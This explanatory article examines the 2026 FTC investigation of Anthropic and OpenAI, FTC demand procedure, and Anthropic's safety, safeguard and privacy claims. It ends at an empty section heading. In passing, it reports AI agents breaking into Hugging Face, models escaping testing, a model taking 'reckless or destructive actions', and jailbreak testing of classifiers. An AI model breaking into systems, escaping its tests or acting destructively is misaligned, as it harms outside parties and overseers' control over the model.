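# Anthropic's safety and promotional claims under FTC consumer-protection scrutiny in 2026

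## The investigation and what is known about it

In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US federal consumer-protection and competition law, opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other artificial intelligence companies over possible harm to consumers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models and is led by Dario Amodei, has presented itself as a company organised around AI safety since its founding in 2021. In October the FTC ordered Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hand over documents, and later that month it ordered Anthropic executives to testify. One person who described the document orders to a reporter said they cover marketing materials as well as safety incidents and safeguards. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent harm from its models, including training, filters, monitoring, access limits and secure test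 environments.

The relevant law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which separately forbids unfair and deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A company breaks the ban on deception if what it says, leaves out or does would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

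The orders are civil investigative demands, which compel recipients to provide documents, written answers or testimony. Reporters often call them civil subpoenas. The FTC accuses a company by filing a complaint, not by issuing a demand. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called filing a complaint "a grave matter" in an interview with MLex, a regulatory news service. As of early December 2026, the FTC had not publicly alleged any violation by Anthropic.

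### How the investigation became public

The New York Post first reported the investigation on 30 September 2026, citing administration officials, and the FTC confirmed it the same day. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported the confirmation that morning. An FTC spokesperson also confirmed the investigation to Axios (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*) and to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*).

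Other outlets relied on unnamed sources. A Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), quoted a senior FTC official. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) at first cited only "a source familiar with the investigations". According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a later version cited a senior FTC official and said that the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. The existence of the investigation is therefore beyond doubt, but many of its details come from less authoritative sources.

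One day earlier, President Trump had hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House. Constantin reports that Amodei signed a voluntary safety accord there, along with Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. Walker describes the accord as a pledge by the companies to police themselves under rules close to their existing practices. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the FTC's move the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents began. The FTC had started work well before the White House lunch, so the accord did not prompt the investigation.

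It is less clear when the investigation began. The spokesperson told CBS News that the agency opened it in the summer. A senior official told the New York Post that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago", but also that it began before the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed that attack in July, about ten weeks before the Post's story, so both statements can be true only if "a few weeks" means about ten weeks or more. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also puts the start before the incident, citing an FTC official who may be the same person. The official who spoke to Reuters said only that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made the matter more urgent.

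The Reuters account is the most plausible, since it allows for early concerns and a formal start later in the summer. The order of events is a clue to what the FTC suspects. If the investigation began before the best-known incident, something else prompted it, and nobody at the agency has said publicly what.

The official who spoke to Reuters called the investigation industry-wide, and the spokesperson declined to name further companies to CNBC. The FTC also plans to seek information from METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. The Reuters story mistakenly lists METR among "top AI developers", while Capelouto and Gold call it a safety watchdog. No official has explained why the FTC included METR, but the group sells no chatbot to the public, so the agency more likely wants what METR knows about other companies' models.

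### The October demands

On Wednesday 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. The news came from Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, an Axios report that relied on one "person familiar" with the matter. According to that person, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about four things:

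- security incidents
- safeguarding practices
- marketing materials
- the company's privacy policies

The same person said the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify about their products, and that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow. METR would fit that description, but the report does not name it.

An FTC spokesperson confirmed part of this the next day. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency acknowledged that it had subpoenaed both companies for information about potential consumer protection violations and declined to comment further. CBS credited Axios for the contents of the demands, and its summary mentions safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards but not marketing materials. Curi (2026) described the scope again on 26 October in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding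 AI safety probe*, but she linked back to her first report and named no new source. The claim that the FTC requested marketing materials therefore rests on the two Axios reports, which both trace back to one unnamed person. The report that the FTC asked for advertising and safeguard records together is credible, since the agency confirmed the reporter's main fact within a day, but it remains unconfirmed.

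The spokesperson mentioned consumer protection, so based on what the agency has confirmed, the demand to Anthropic is a consumer-protection matter, where the tests of deception and unfairness apply. The FTC also uses the same kind of demand to enforce competition law. For example, a May 2025 demand to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, concerned possible boycotts and collusion, according to Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*.

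The FTC sent the demands for testimony on Monday 26 October. An agency spokesperson told Curi directly that they had gone to Anthropic executives. The spokesperson added that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands but gave no details, so Anthropic is the only company the agency has named as a recipient.

Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to investors before a public sale of shares, appeared on the same day. No source reports that the FTC chose the date for that reason. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that the company would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thought the day's news supported the second warning. Companies list such risks broadly, partly to protect themselves from later claims by shareholders, so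 the warnings are not an admission. They are also the closest Anthropic has come to responding publicly, since it did not reply to requests for comment from Axios or Reuters when the investigation became public.

Curi's report of 26 October appears to be the latest published news of the investigation as of early December 2026.

### Why the request for marketing does not single out Anthropic

The FTC reportedly sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day, of about the same length and covering the same four subjects. Whatever led the FTC to ask for marketing materials applied to both companies, so the reported facts do not show that it doubts what Anthropic says about safety.

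The FTC had requested information about safety and promotion together from other companies a year before it sent Anthropic a demand. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. MLex's *US FTC begins probe of AI-powered chatbots under wide-ranging 6(b) authority* (2025) lists OpenAI among the recipients, but not Anthropic. Alongside questions about monitoring for harm, the order's public text includes questions about how the companies use "disclosures, advertising, and other representations" to tell users about a product's capabilities and possible negative effects.

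The comparison with the 2025 order is limited because that order came under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency collect information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The 2026 demands belong to an investigation of possible violations. The description of the demands to Anthropic and OpenAI as having "the same scope" means only that one person summarised two long documents in the same words. Either demand could contain pointed questions about particular statements that the other lacks. Until someone publishes the texts, the request for marketing is weak evidence about what the FTC thinks of Anthropic's claims.

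### What is not public

Outsiders could see much more of the FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI. The agency sent the company a 20-page letter asking about its technology, customers, privacy safeguards and data security. The Washington Post published the letter, so Fortune (2023) could report that the agency was asking whether OpenAI had broken the law by scraping public data and by publishing false information through its chatbot. No comparable text has surfaced in 2026, so several basic facts are not publicly known.

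- The wording of the demands. This includes the period they cover, the products they concern, the deadline for answering and any advertisement or policy they quote. An earlier set of FTC orders, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI among others in January 2024 for a study of AI investments and partnerships, gave the companies 45 days. Nothing similar is known here.
- The names of the executives. Reports speak only of "Anthropic executives". Amodei would be an obvious witness, since he speaks for the company on safety more than anyone else does, but neither the FTC nor Anthropic has said whether he received a demand.
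- Whether anyone has testified. A recipient can ask the FTC to cancel or narrow a demand, and the agency publishes its rulings on such petitions, as it did for NewsGuard. No ruling on a petition from Anthropic appears to have come out. That leaves open a petition still awaiting a decision, as well as quiet negotiation with the agency's staff, which would leave no public trace.
- Who else is under investigation. The FTC has not named the other companies whose staff received demands to testify. It has not said whether METR has received its request, and METR's position on the matter is equally unknown.
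- The conduct that the FTC suspects, if it suspects any in particular. Neither the confirmation to CBS News nor the one to ABC News described specific conduct, as Bot Mutiny noted.

Ferguson's public remarks give some hints on the last point. About a week before the news broke, he suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if the tests end in real hacks, according to the BNN Bloomberg story. That remark concerns harm to outsiders, which would point towards unfairness more than deception. He has also said that AI firms are trying to frighten Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, as Walker reports. That complaint is about the companies' warnings and has little to do with what they promise their customers. In these remarks he did not mention a specific advertisement, privacy promise or system card (the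 report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, behaviour and safeguards).

On 14 October, the day of the document demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, as Curi reported. The FTC has not stated any allegations against Anthropic, so any account of which of the company's claims interest the agency has to rely on the four reported subjects of the demand and on the law.

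## Why the FTC asks for advertising and safeguard records together

To show that a company advertised a safeguard deceptively, an investigator needs both the advertisements and the safeguard records. The advertisements show what the company told customers, and the records show whether the safeguard worked as described. This is the simplest explanation for the reported scope of the FTC's demand to Anthropic. It would also hold for almost any company under investigation for deception, so the scope gives little idea of what the FTC suspects in this case.

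### How a civil investigative demand works

Section 20 of the FTC Act (U.S. Code *§ 57b–1*) lets the FTC send a civil investigative demand to anyone it has reason to believe may hold documents or information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The recipient need not be a suspect, so the FTC could also use one to question METR. The threshold for a complaint is higher, since the agency needs reason to believe that someone has violated the law, according to a memo on its own powers (FTC, 2025). According to the same memo, the FTC's consumer-protection bureau may use only these demands, and not ordinary subpoenas, to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. Its use of a demand therefore doesn't show how serious the agency thinks a case is.

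FTC staff cannot issue a demand until the agency's commissioners have adopted a resolution authorising compulsory orders in the matter and a commissioner has personally signed the demand. Each demand must state the conduct under investigation and the legal provision that applies to it. Anthropic therefore knows more about the FTC's purpose than the public does, but perhaps not much more, because a copy of the resolution is sufficient notice of the purpose under the FTC's rules of practice (Code of Federal Regulations, *Nonadjudicative Procedures*, 2023).

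The FTC can serve a demand by hand or by registered mail. The recipient then has 14 days to meet the agency's staff, in person or by telephone, and must bring people who know how it keeps its records. Senior staff can change the terms or extend the deadlines, which matters when a demand runs to more than 50 pages. A recipient that still objects can petition the commissioners to limit or quash (cancel) the demand, but must file within 20 days of service, or before the date for producing documents if that comes sooner. The commissioners normally consider only objections the recipient has already raised with staff, and they have 40 days to rule.

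If the FTC served Anthropic on 14 October, the day it sent the document demand, the meeting was due by 28 October and any petition by 3 November, unless staff allowed more time. A ruling on a petition filed on 3 November would be due by 13 December, so a petition could still be pending. Petitions go on the public record, except for confidential passages, so people should eventually be able to see any formal challenge.

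The FTC sent its demands for testimony on 26 October, twelve days after its demands for documents, when Anthropic had probably handed over very few documents. In Curi's report of 15 October, a source had already described the plan to question executives. The testimony demands are therefore poor evidence that investigators had found something in the company's files.

A company that produces documents must certify under oath that it has handed over everything the demand covers, and it also answers written questions under oath. It may withhold privileged material, such as a lawyer's confidential advice, but it must list each item in a log with the date, authors, recipients and the reason for withholding it. If lawyers reviewed the wording of a launch announcement, investigators could learn from the log when they did and who took part, but not what the lawyers advised.

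Witnesses testify under oath at a private hearing. They may bring a lawyer, but they can refuse to answer only if a privilege or another legal right allows it. The FTC can summon a particular person or require a company to choose people to speak for it on listed subjects. The company's chosen witnesses must testify to everything it knows or could reasonably find out about those subjects, and their answers bind it. The reports about Anthropic's executives do not make clear whether the FTC summoned particular people or required the company to choose witnesses.

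If a recipient refuses to comply with a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce it, because the agency has no power to punish the refusal. The court can hold anyone who disobeys its order in contempt.

Documents and transcripts go to an FTC custodian for official use, though the agency may share confidential material with other enforcement agencies under conditions. Investigations are normally nonpublic. According to the FTC's memo, its press office may confirm one if the target has already disclosed it in a press release or public filing. Otherwise, the commissioners must decide that disclosure is in the public interest. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the inquiry, along with models that escaped testing. The prospectus came out almost four weeks after the FTC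 confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Unless one of the companies had announced the investigation earlier, the commissioners probably chose to confirm it.

An investigation can end in closure, a settlement or a complaint. The FTC closes a case when it sees no public interest in corrective action, and it can reopen it at any time. A recipient may never hear that its case is over, so under the rules it no longer has to preserve documents for the investigation after twelve months without a written communication from staff. In a settlement, the company accepts a consent order, a set of binding duties, usually without admitting a violation. The FTC takes public comments on the proposed order, normally for 30 days, before deciding whether to make it final. Without a settlement, the agency can file a complaint before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction.

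### What each kind of record could prove

The four reported subjects of the document demand, together with the testimony, cover most of what the FTC would need for a Section 5 case. The table shows which parts of a case each could support.

| Evidence | What it can show | Use in a deception case | Use in an unfairness case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing materials | The wording of a claim, its date and its audience | That the company made the claim, and how a reasonable customer would understand it | Whether customers had enough warning to avoid a harm |
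| Safeguarding practices | Which tests and protections existed, and when | Whether the claim was true, and what evidence the company held when it made it | What better protection would have cost |
| Security incidents | What went wrong, whom it hurt and when the company found out | Whether later claims left out something important | Whether the injury was substantial |
| Privacy policies | Specific promises about customers' data | A promise to compare with what the company did | Whether customers knew how the company would use their data |
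| Executive testimony | Who knew of a test result and who approved the wording | How the company arrived at the claim | What the company knew about a risk |

The FTC's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, depended on comparing the company's advertising with its internal tests. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the agency's consumer-protection bureau, said in March that the FTC alleged Workado had claimed 98.3% accuracy, while the tool was correct only 53.2% of the time on non-academic text in the company's internal tests (*Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, 2026). The FTC needed the test result to challenge the claim, and the result mattered as much as it did because Workado had not sold the tool only for academic essays.

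Some claims describe a company's efforts rather than a measurable result. Mufarrige also cited the FTC's 2025 action against the operators of Pornhub, whom the agency accused of deceiving users about their efforts to crack down on child sexual abuse material. An investigator can check such a claim only against records of what the company did to find and remove the material. Similarly, if a developer promised to test its models in a certain way before release, an investigator would need to compare that promise with records of the testing.

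Privacy policies contain definite promises, but Mufarrige argued that privacy is often a secondary consideration for buyers, so those promises may be less likely to affect their choices. He made an exception for products whose sellers advertise privacy as a core attribute. On that view, an investigator would need the marketing materials to find out how much the privacy policy mattered. Mufarrige was giving his own opinion, and the commissioners may see it differently.

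Incident records are more useful for proving unfairness than deception, because they can document an injury. The FTC has recently insisted on this kind of proof. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the complaint had not alleged enough facts to show that injury was likely. In a deception case an incident may prove little, since a safeguard can fail once and still work as well as the company advertised.

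Executives' knowledge may also matter less than the demands for their testimony suggest. The definition of deception does not mention intent, so a company can deceive customers with a claim that its managers sincerely believed. Knowledge becomes important if the FTC seeks refunds or damages for consumers after an administrative order, because it must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Testimony can also show who read a test report, which the report itself seldom records.

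### An invented example

Suppose an imaginary developer, Larkmere, launches a model called Tern. The launch post states that Tern's safeguards "block 99% of attempts to misuse it for hacking". A week earlier, Larkmere's safety team had reported that the safeguards stopped 990 of 1,000 requests for hacking help that testers made in a single message (99%), and 168 of 200 that they spread over a longer conversation (84%). The day before the launch, a communications manager wrote to a colleague: "Can we cut 'in single-message tests'? It's clunky." The colleague agreed.

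The launch post proves that Larkmere made the claim in those words on that date. Visitor records for the page might show whether its readers were ordinary customers or mainly journalists and researchers. An investigator could not determine from the post whether the 99% figure was correct.

The test report shows that Larkmere had evidence for the 99% figure, but only for single messages, and that its safety team had found a lower figure, 84%, for longer conversations. Together with the post, the report supports an argument that Larkmere misled readers who took "attempts" to mean all attempts. The FTC would still have to show that reasonable readers understood the word that way and that the difference could have affected which model they chose. Larkmere might reply that its testers designed the longer conversations to be unusually hard, so 84% understates how well the safeguards work in normal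 use.

Of the documents, the email would look worst in a newspaper but proves the least on its own. It shows that two employees knew about a qualification and removed it, but not that either had seen the 84% figure, and the manager's stated reason was style. Investigators could question both of them under oath about what they had read. The email's importance also depends on the test report. If the safeguards had stopped 197 of the 200 longer requests, or 98.5%, the email would still be embarrassing, but the post would be very nearly accurate.

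Suppose a hacker gets past Tern's safeguards a month after the launch. This would not contradict the launch post, because a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts lets through one in a hundred. An investigator would need to know how many people had tried. The incident would matter more if Larkmere's engineers traced it to the weakness in longer conversations and the company left the post unchanged.

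### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

The FTC has asked an AI developer for this combination of records before. On 13 July 2023 The Washington Post published a partly redacted copy of the agency's demand to OpenAI. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices in privacy or data security, or had engaged in such practices in ways that risked harming consumers, including their reputations. These questions are broad enough to cover most of what a chatbot company does. If the FTC described its purpose to Anthropic in similar terms, the company may not know which of its statements are at issue.

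In *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit found the focus on advertising particularly striking. The FTC asked for all advertisements and public statements about the capabilities and accuracy of OpenAI's products, and for everything the company had told the public about their limitations and risks. It also requested detailed descriptions of how OpenAI marketed the products to businesses, and research into how well consumers understood them. That research could help show whether a claim was likely to mislead, since a company that has surveyed its customers may know how they read its claims.

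LexBlog's *FTC Launches Anticipated Investigation of OpenAI Inc* (2023) reported that the same demand asked how OpenAI had built, tested and advertised its models, and how it dealt with hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The FTC also asked how OpenAI prevented and remedied disclosures of personal information and false or disparaging statements about individuals. These were the incidents that worried regulators in 2023, before AI agents broke into other companies' systems. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* described the investigation as an effort to determine whether OpenAI met the FTC's standards for privacy, data security and advertising. Each of the four subjects reported in 2026 therefore has at least a rough counterpart in the 2023 demand.

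The FTC's early steps followed the rules. The agency told OpenAI to arrange a telephone meeting within 14 days and to stop any routine destruction of relevant documents, according to The National's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman disappointed by leak disclosing FTC's ChatGPT probe* (2023). Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it followed the law and would work with the agency. In September 2023 Senator Ted Cruz cited the demand in a letter to Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, and objected that Congress had given the agency no explicit authority to police AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023).

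More than three years after the FTC asked OpenAI for its advertisements and test records, there is no public finding about either. The agency does not appear to have filed a complaint, announced a settlement or said that it had closed the case. A public-records request by Wayne (2025), *FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, does not clarify the outcome, because it concerned anticompetitive practices and shows no result.

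### Whether the request for marketing is routine

A sceptic could conclude from the 2023 demand that investigators ask for marketing materials in every consumer-protection case, and that the request to Anthropic reveals nothing about what the FTC suspects. Other requests to AI companies support this view, including the FTC's 2025 study order to seven chatbot companies. In June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It also demanded records on advertising and on how the company keeps users engaged, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The FTC's marketing request need not concern safety, because, as Curi pointed out, unfair or deceptive practices can include how a company charges for its services.

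The sceptic is mostly right. The FTC could be expected to ask for marketing materials in a consumer-protection investigation of any large AI company, so the request should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely a deception case is.

Still, investigators often make this request because they cannot prove a claim was deceptive without establishing what the company claimed. Once they have the advertisements and the safeguard records, they can compare the two, so an investigation that started with a hacking incident could end in a charge about a launch post. The reported scope is also slight evidence that the FTC cares about more than the harm AI agents had done to outsiders, since it would otherwise have less use for privacy policies and advertisements. Asking for them keeps a deception case possible but does not show that the FTC prefers one.

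The wording of the FTC's requests would be much better evidence of its suspicions than the subjects they cover. A request for all advertisements would fit any case, while one that quoted a sentence from an Anthropic launch post and asked for the tests behind it would point to a particular suspicion. State investigators have already cited a specific company statement in a subpoena to OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued it in August 2026 and defined the July intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post about it, as it stood on 6 August. Later edits to the post therefore cannot change what the subpoena covers, and investigators have a fixed version of OpenAI's account to compare with its records. If the FTC's demand refers to Anthropic's posts or policies in the same way, the company already knows which of its statements the agency is checking.

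## What Anthropic says about safety, and to whom

Anthropic makes six kinds of claim that FTC staff could compare with its records. It describes itself as a safety company, compares its models with others, promises to follow certain procedures, reports how well its safeguards work, makes promises about customers' data and announces what its models have achieved. Some of these claims appear on web pages for customers, and others in policies and filings that few customers read. The audience matters legally because the test for deception depends on how the people who see a claim would reasonably understand it.

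### What consumers can read

On its website, Anthropic calls itself "an AI safety and research company" working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI systems. In October 2026, the page description for Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) included those words. Search engines may show a page description under a link, so people can see this wording without opening any of the company's policies.

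Anthropic makes a more formal version of the claim on the cover of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which refers to its "commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Outsiders can verify this structure, but customers can't judge from it how safe Claude is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looks like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body.

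Anthropic made a more definite claim on 9 June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards and was offered only to selected partners. Here "safe" mostly means hard to misuse, since Anthropic was explaining why it could now sell the public a model whose hacking skills it considered dangerous.

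In the launch post, Anthropic also compared models on alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers and users intend. It reported a low level of misbehaviour, "similar to that of Opus 4.8", its next most capable model at the time. In the system card, it made the bolder claim that Mythos 5 shows "more aligned behavior than models from other developers". It also ranked Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview there, and said that Mythos 5 sometimes engages in "reckless or destructive actions". If Anthropic had wanted to use alignment to win customers from its rivals, it would more likely have put the comparison with their models in the launch post.

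Anthropic has since explained what it means by such comparisons. Its *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, says that a model is "safer than its predecessor" if it "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Evals are tests of a model's behaviour. Under this definition, the claim can be checked against the scores, but it is narrower than a customer might suppose. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager could easily take "safer" to cover everything the chatbot does.

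### The safeguards on Claude Fable

In its launch post of 9 November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic wrote that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and that these allow general release. Because Anthropic gives the safeguards as its reason for selling the model to everyone, a claim about them is also a claim about the product.

The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect certain kinds of requests. At launch they covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable. Anthropic promised to tell users when this happened, and said in June that it happened in less than 5% of sessions.

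Anthropic made several claims in the launch post about how well the safeguards work:

- They were "robust enough for a general release".
- On a set of hacking tests, the classifiers stopped Fable "from making any progress". A caption adds that nobody in these tests tried to evade the safeguards.
- An external bug bounty produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past the safeguards that works on many different requests.
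- An external partner, which Anthropic did not name, found Fable's safeguards against harmful hacking requests the most robust of any model it tested. Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful "single-turn" requests.

Anthropic included the qualification "single-turn", unlike the imaginary developer Larkmere, which cut similar words from its launch post. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test, and it called complete prevention "likely impossible". The partner's comparison is vaguer because the only other models Anthropic named were two of its own, so readers cannot tell whether Fable beat any competitor.

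The safeguards have changed since June. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. The first classifier caught harmful requests, requests that could serve either medicine or weapons, and a wide margin of almost certainly harmless ones. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to permit more of the harmless requests and retrained it. In the company's own tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught the dangerous requests, so fewer interruptions need not mean weaker protection. But an investigator checking the company's use of the word "strong" would have to know which version of the classifier was running at the time.

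Anthropic's launch post omitted one safeguard, a restriction on using Fable to develop other advanced language models, which the company disclosed only in the system card. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called this the damaging part of the safety story and contrasted it with the hacking and biology filters, which notify users when they apply. Anthropic later reversed course and began notifying users, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Unlike the usual doubts about safeguards, Lambert's objection was that customers might get a weaker product without knowing it, which would be a consumer-protection problem even if the safeguard worked perfectly.

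### Privacy promises to business buyers

Anthropic's most specific promises to business buyers concern their data. In the June launch post, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability for 30 days to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It promised, "We won't use this data to train new Claude models", and ruled out any other purpose unrelated to safety. It also said it would log all human access and delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases".

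Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on technology, reports in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the exceptions are in a separate document for business customers. It notes that consumer subscriptions already had a retention period, and it still advises caution about what consumers type into these tools. Anthropic addressed its June promises to businesses, so the same terms may not apply to consumers.

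Business customers disliked the new policy. Some companies want zero data retention, meaning the AI provider keeps no copy of their requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September along with new privacy safeguards for businesses. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports the claim that the new system "gives customers complete privacy", equivalent to zero data retention. "Complete" is a much riskier word than "in almost all cases", because a single exception would make it false.

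These buyers cared enough about privacy to make Anthropic change its offer within three months, which does not fit Mufarrige's view that privacy is often secondary. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. This is some evidence that the privacy promises affected purchases, at least by companies.

### The CRISPR-like discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. As of early October nobody knew what the new system does.

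Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater degree than Anthropic suggested, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

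The reply is a privacy claim, and it answers only part of the objection. If it is true, the Copenhagen team's conversations with Claude did not lead Anthropic to the enzymes, and the two groups may each have found the same thing in public databases. The reply does not address how much human scientists steered the agents. Anthropic holds records of the scientists' instructions, which would help settle that question.

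The amount of human help also matters in Anthropic's other scientific announcements. In the June launch post, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had matched or beaten skilled people at designing proteins with "no human assistance", and that it had done new genomics research with "only high-level human input". A drug company deciding whether to pay for Claude would want to know what those phrases mean. None of these announcements is about safety, but advertising law ordinarily covers claims about what a product can do.

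### Promises and warnings to policymakers

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published policy on which risks it tests for and what protections it applies as its models grow more capable. Anyone can read it, but it mainly interests officials, researchers and other developers.

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was to halt development if its models' capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. Earlier versions of its safety framework made this binding, but early in 2026 the company replaced the commitment with nonbinding roadmaps and a more flexible framework. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, compares the history of the promise with the company's valuation. Anthropic had the binding commitment when it was worth $4 billion, kept it at $183 billion in September 2025 and removed it at $380 billion. The post does not claim that money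 caused the change, and the dates cannot show that it did. Any customer who chose Claude in 2025 because of the promise now has a supplier that no longer makes it.

Anthropic revised the policy again later in the year. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. It also lists changes to what Anthropic redacts from these reports and to how it governs and reviews them. If a company can change a threshold between reports, the threshold describes its current practice and commits it to very little.

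Anthropic also said on 9 October that it publishes risk reports under the policy "every three to six months". Its February and August 2026 reports are six months apart, so it has kept to that schedule.

These technical documents can also be less flattering than the launch posts. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

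Amodei has addressed policymakers more directly. In June 2026 he argued in a long post on his personal website that regulators were moving too slowly. He wrote that nobody could still deny how powerful or risky AI is, and that Mythos, his own company's product, had demonstrated "very real risks to cyber security". The post supports an image of Anthropic as a company that knows how dangerous AI is because it builds it. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

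The Financial Times measured how often Anthropic talks about risk, regulation or restrictions. It counted terms such as "harmful", "dangerous" and "misaligned" in official statements, social media posts and articles by the company or Amodei. In 2026 such terms made up about 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ars Technica republished the article on 22 June as *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

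| Word | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "risk" | 336 | 30 |
| "safeguard" | 121 | 33 |
| "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 |

The count is good evidence of what Anthropic talks about but weaker evidence of how much it warns. "Vulnerability" may well be a sales word, since Anthropic promotes Mythos as a tool for finding flaws in software, and "safeguard" usually describes something reassuring. Even excluding "vulnerability", Anthropic still used the other two words about seven times as often as OpenAI. The Financial Times also found that Anthropic used risk and regulation language about half as much as in the same period of 2023, and that its communications were positive in tone overall, though less so than OpenAI's.

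The article appeared just after the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, and critics blamed Anthropic for opposite reasons. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Amodei's "ridiculous fear-mongering" had caused the ban. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that Anthropic had downplayed a partner's warning about a way around Fable's guardrails. Sacks's accusation is closer to a consumer-protection case, because it concerns whether a safeguard sold to the public worked as Anthropic had described.

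### Warnings to investors

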